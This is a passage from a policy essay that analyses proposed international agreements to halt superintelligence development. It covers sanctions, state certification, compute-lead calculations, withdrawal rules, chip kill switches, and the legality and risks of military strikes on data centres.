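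Critics also point out that the United States could pressure members one at a time. Suppose ten members agree to share any losses, and the United States imposes a loss of 20 on one of them. Each member then bears 2, which may be tolerable. If five have already left after accepting private deals, the remaining five bear 4 each, so every departure makes leaving more tempting. Defenders suggest heavy penalties for defecting, but these would also make governments more reluctant to join. Defenders concede that the plan works only if leaders deeply believe that superintelligence threatens their countries, including by letting one superpower dominate them permanently.

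Leicht doubts that they would. He says the proposal is honest about what it would take for middle powers to influence American and Chinese AI development, but he thinks those requirements show that the task is infeasible. In his view, the plan has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", and it asks overstretched governments to spend their influence on a global mission. He would rather they prepare for the misuse and economic disruption that AI may bring.

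Sanctions would also be weakest when members needed them most, because a superpower that thinks superintelligence is two years away may accept almost any temporary economic loss to get it. The plan has a better chance if members start early, but fewer governments are likely to think the danger justifies the cost at that stage.

### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a milder scheme modelled on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if its government doesn't meet them. Under the proposal, an International AI Organization would inspect each state's regulation of AI and certify the state rather than individual companies. Leaving the companies to national regulators should reassure governments that fear foreign inspectors would steal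 secrets.

Certified states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states specialized chips and other inputs. An uncertified state would have to choose between adopting the standards and losing part of its market, much as non-members of the Montreal Protocol did.

The scheme's best idea is to make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Sanctions usually fail because each state hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. Here, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default and states would have to organize to avoid it. The weakness is that the threat depends on a few large markets. Trager and colleagues warn that if an important state left, others might drop the requirement in turn, and the agreement might not survive.

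The scheme covers only civilian AI. Losing foreign customers is a serious threat to a country that wants to export software, but a government that wants superintelligence for its armed forces does not need them. Import bans also depend on knowing which AI went into a product, which is much harder to establish than an airliner's country of origin. The scheme could support a stricter agreement by raising standards almost everywhere, but it could not stop a determined military programme.

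### A treaty to end war

Elias Carayannis and John Draper propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty to address the danger that states will fight over superintelligence or with it. They argue that a superintelligence created in a world where war is normal might help one state try to dominate the others, or might wage war for itself. Under the treaty, states would formally commit to universal peace and accept further rules on AI and cyberweapons. The proposal draws on Kant's idea of a league to end all wars.

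A treaty of this kind could ease the trust dilemma, because a state that expects peace has less to fear from a rival's lead. But a promise of peace does not keep chips from a state that refuses to join, or make a badly built system controllable. The treaty would also partly conflict with MIRI's draft, which relies on the threat of force to stop a holdout.

### How long a lead in computing power lasts

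Chip controls buy time, but better training methods gradually reduce the compute that a given result requires. If members have *R* times as much compute as a non-member, and methods become *g* times as efficient each year, the non-member can match what the members can do today after

*t* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

With a twentyfold lead and a threefold yearly gain, the time *t* is ln 20 / ln 3, or about 2.7 years. Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure from a 2024 study of past progress. A ninefold yearly gain would halve the time.

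Estimates of the United States' lead over China depend on what they compare. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much new AI compute as China since 2022, which gives a lead of 1.8 years. Huawei's 2026 chips will have about a twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's, which gives a lead of 2.9 years. Both countries would be members under MIRI's draft agreement, so it is more useful to compare today's largest data centre, which has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, with what a smaller state might have.

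| Non-member's compute, in H100s | Lead of the largest data centre | Years to catch up at a threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 81,000 (Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia) | 14 times | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 113 times | 4.3 |
| 4,700 | 241 times | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,134 times | 6.4 |
| 16 | 71,000 times | 10.2 |

MIRI says that a state with little compute would need "many years of research" to overcome the coalition's advantage by finding better methods. If better methods tripled what a non-member could do with its compute each year, it would need five years or more only if it started with fewer than about 4,700 H100s. That many would cost about $145 million at the 2025 price, which many governments could afford if they could find a seller. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 140 times as many into China by the end of 2025. A coalition that included China would close that route,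 but a network that smuggled less than 1 per cent as many chips could supply another state with 4,700.

Countries other than China and the United States have also received nearly twice as much new compute as China since 2022, so several of them must already have far more than 4,700 H100s. MIRI's claim is therefore reasonable for a poor state that starts with almost nothing, but not for every possible holdout. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would fail within "a couple of years" as the next closest country caught up.

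The formula leaves out several things that could greatly change the answer, including changes in a non-member's stock of chips. If the stock doubled every year, a twentyfold lead would last 1.7 years instead of 2.7. If chips broke or became obsolete faster than the state could replace them, the lead would last longer.

Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own. Another jump of that size would reduce a twentyfold lead to less than threefold and leave about eleven months. Scher and colleagues also worry that different approaches to AI could need far fewer chips, which would make the formula useless.

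However, the threefold gain came from a worldwide industry whose leading companies published many of their methods. If members stopped most of that research, a non-member would have to rely on its own scientists and a few chips for experiments. If the yearly gain fell to 1.5 times, a twentyfold lead would last more than seven years. MIRI's "many years" therefore depends at least as much on the ban on research as on the chip controls. The ban is much harder to enforce than the controls, because a few people can work on a new method with ordinary computers.

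The current gap between models is another reason for caution, because the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American ones, far less than the 1.8 years the formula gives. Followers can learn from the leader's methods and outputs, which would be harder if the leader stopped. But a non-member would start with every model already released, since members could not take those back.

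Finally, nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs. If it takes ten times as much as the largest data centre can now provide, each time in the table grows by about 2.1 years. If the right method would work on a much smaller computer, the lead may already be shorter than the table shows. The calculation is most useful as a warning that members will have to keep tightening their limits. After three years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. The draft lets its technical director tighten the limits immediately for thirty days, but the United States and China must both approve any extension.

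### Leaving the agreement

A member may want to leave if it sees an outsider catching up, and proposals differ widely on how to treat that member. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice before leaving. He imagines an agreement between the NATO states and China to limit training. A non-member that was far behind then gets enough chips to reach the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so with a notice period no longer than that, members could lift their own limits before the outsider was ready.

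This works only if members notice the construction at once. If they discover it after two months, the data centre will be ready two months before they are free to respond. Finke's period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study of exit clauses. He would give members no right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He also proposes that the agreement end after five years unless members agree on conditions for relaxing it or extend it by two years.

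MIRI's draft agreement requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During those months, the state must hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines while other members watch. After leaving, it remains subject to Article XII if it works towards superintelligence.

The two rules address different dangers. Members need to be able to catch up quickly if the main danger is that a rival will control a superintelligence, and the London naval treaties let their signatories do this with battleships. But if the main danger is that nobody will control it, a second project only makes disaster more likely, and letting members leave to join the race defeats the agreement's purpose.

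The weakness of MIRI's rule is that a state that wants to build superintelligence gains nothing by giving notice, because it would lose its chips before it could use them. It would do better to stay a member and cheat, or to renounce the agreement without warning. The rule therefore takes chips only from states that leave honestly, and stopping any other state depends entirely on detection and enforcement. The rule may also discourage states from joining.

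The drafters mention stronger barriers that they did not adopt. The United States and China could each hold a switch that would permanently disable the other's chips, or new chips could stop working unless several members kept renewing the chips' licences. *Part III* of a series on such hardware (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. Two rival blocs might each design one processor in a pair, so that neither had to trust the other's work.

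Members would still have to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one chip in a thousand would give a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. They expect some small groups of chips to escape such a system, but think it could still govern the most powerful models. If two governments shared a switch that could disable the chips, it would be much less dangerous for one of them to leave the agreement, but either could also use the switch to cripple the other's AI in an unrelated dispute.

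### Would force be lawful?

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force to protect international peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 and adds that the speed of the threat may require members to act first. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the If Anyone Builds It book website, says its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

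Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, though others read Article 51 of the UN Charter more strictly. Far fewer accept force against a danger that may develop later. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, it argued that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. An attack on a data centre would be even harder to justify, because the owner may not intend to attack anyone and may believe that its system will be safe.

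Members also cannot make such strikes lawful by agreeing among themselves that they are. Their promise not to treat a strike as aggression cannot bind a non-member, which never consented to it. A treaty cannot override the UN Charter either, and one that permits aggression would probably be void.

Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorized training above the limits counts as aimed at superintelligence. A non-member that trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 could therefore meet this part of the test for military action, even if it only wanted a better translation service. Article XII still requires the action to be necessary and proportionate, but the members would decide whether it was.

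Kant's objection to one-sided authority also applies here. The draft would let only members own AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence, so it claims authority over non-members too. Ordinary members could suggest amendments, but only the United States and China would vote on them. A state that declined to join would therefore be refusing a junior position, not an equal place under common laws. Kant's category of the unjust enemy might cover a government that openly built a system likely to kill everyone, but hardly one that only refused to sign.

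The Security Council offers a much firmer legal basis, since its decisions bind non-members too. But even if the United States and China supported it, MIRI's coalition would need the other three permanent members, Russia, Britain and France, not to veto it. The middle-powers proposal has no realistic chance of authorization, because its two main targets could veto it.

Members have a stronger legal case when they refuse to sell chips. States have long controlled exports of weapons and related technology, and a refusal to trade is not an armed attack. Cyber sabotage falls in between, because lawyers disagree about how much damage it must do to count as force.

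### Would force prevent a war or start one?

MIRI argues that states would act against a dangerous project anyway, so the agreement should include Article XII to state the conditions in advance. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses a similar forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect great powers to attack a rival's AI data centres with cyberweapons or even missiles. Clear rules might deter a state from starting a dangerous project. Public explanations and limited aims might also persuade the target that a strike was not the beginning of an invasion.

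But a threat based on the risk of extinction is hard to limit. Suppose that a strike is certain to stop a project but leads to a war that does the members *W* in damage, while the project has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe that would do them *L* in damage. They gain by striking whenever *pL* is greater than *W*. If they think the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the war, a chance of about one in a thousand is enough. At such low probabilities most alarms will be false, so members that reasoned this way could fight many unnecessary wars. The draft requires credible evidence and the use of other measures first, which is meant to prevent this, but a government that believes it has only days to act may not wait.

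A non-member that expected a strike would also have reason to hide its chips underground, spread them among several sites or hurry to finish before the attack. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one of 1,000. A strike might therefore destroy a large data centre but miss a smaller, hidden one, and it could not erase training methods that researchers already know.

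Threats of force are also least credible against the outsiders that matter most, such as Russia, India and Pakistan. These states have nuclear weapons, so members could not be confident that an attack on a data centre would stay limited. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how states can deal with a government that seeks forbidden technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world survived that failure, but by MIRI's own account it would not survive a similar one with superintelligence.

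Iran is closer to the case Article XII describes, and the drafters list the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, which left outsiders less certain about its remaining uranium. By August 2026 the United States and Iran had been at war for five months. *The Chinese Debate on the Mecca Agreement* (Ragozzino, 2026) describes a stalemate, with restrictions on ports and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The 2025 strikes may not have caused that war, but they did not bring the quick, verified end to the danger that Article XII requires before members stop.

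Force would therefore be most likely to help a coalition that already included the United States, China and nearly every other state with many chips. The remaining targets would be few and weak, and the Security Council might agree to act. A smaller coalition would need to use force more often, against stronger states and with less legal authority. It would also be much more likely to cause the great-power war that Katzke and Futerman expect from a race.
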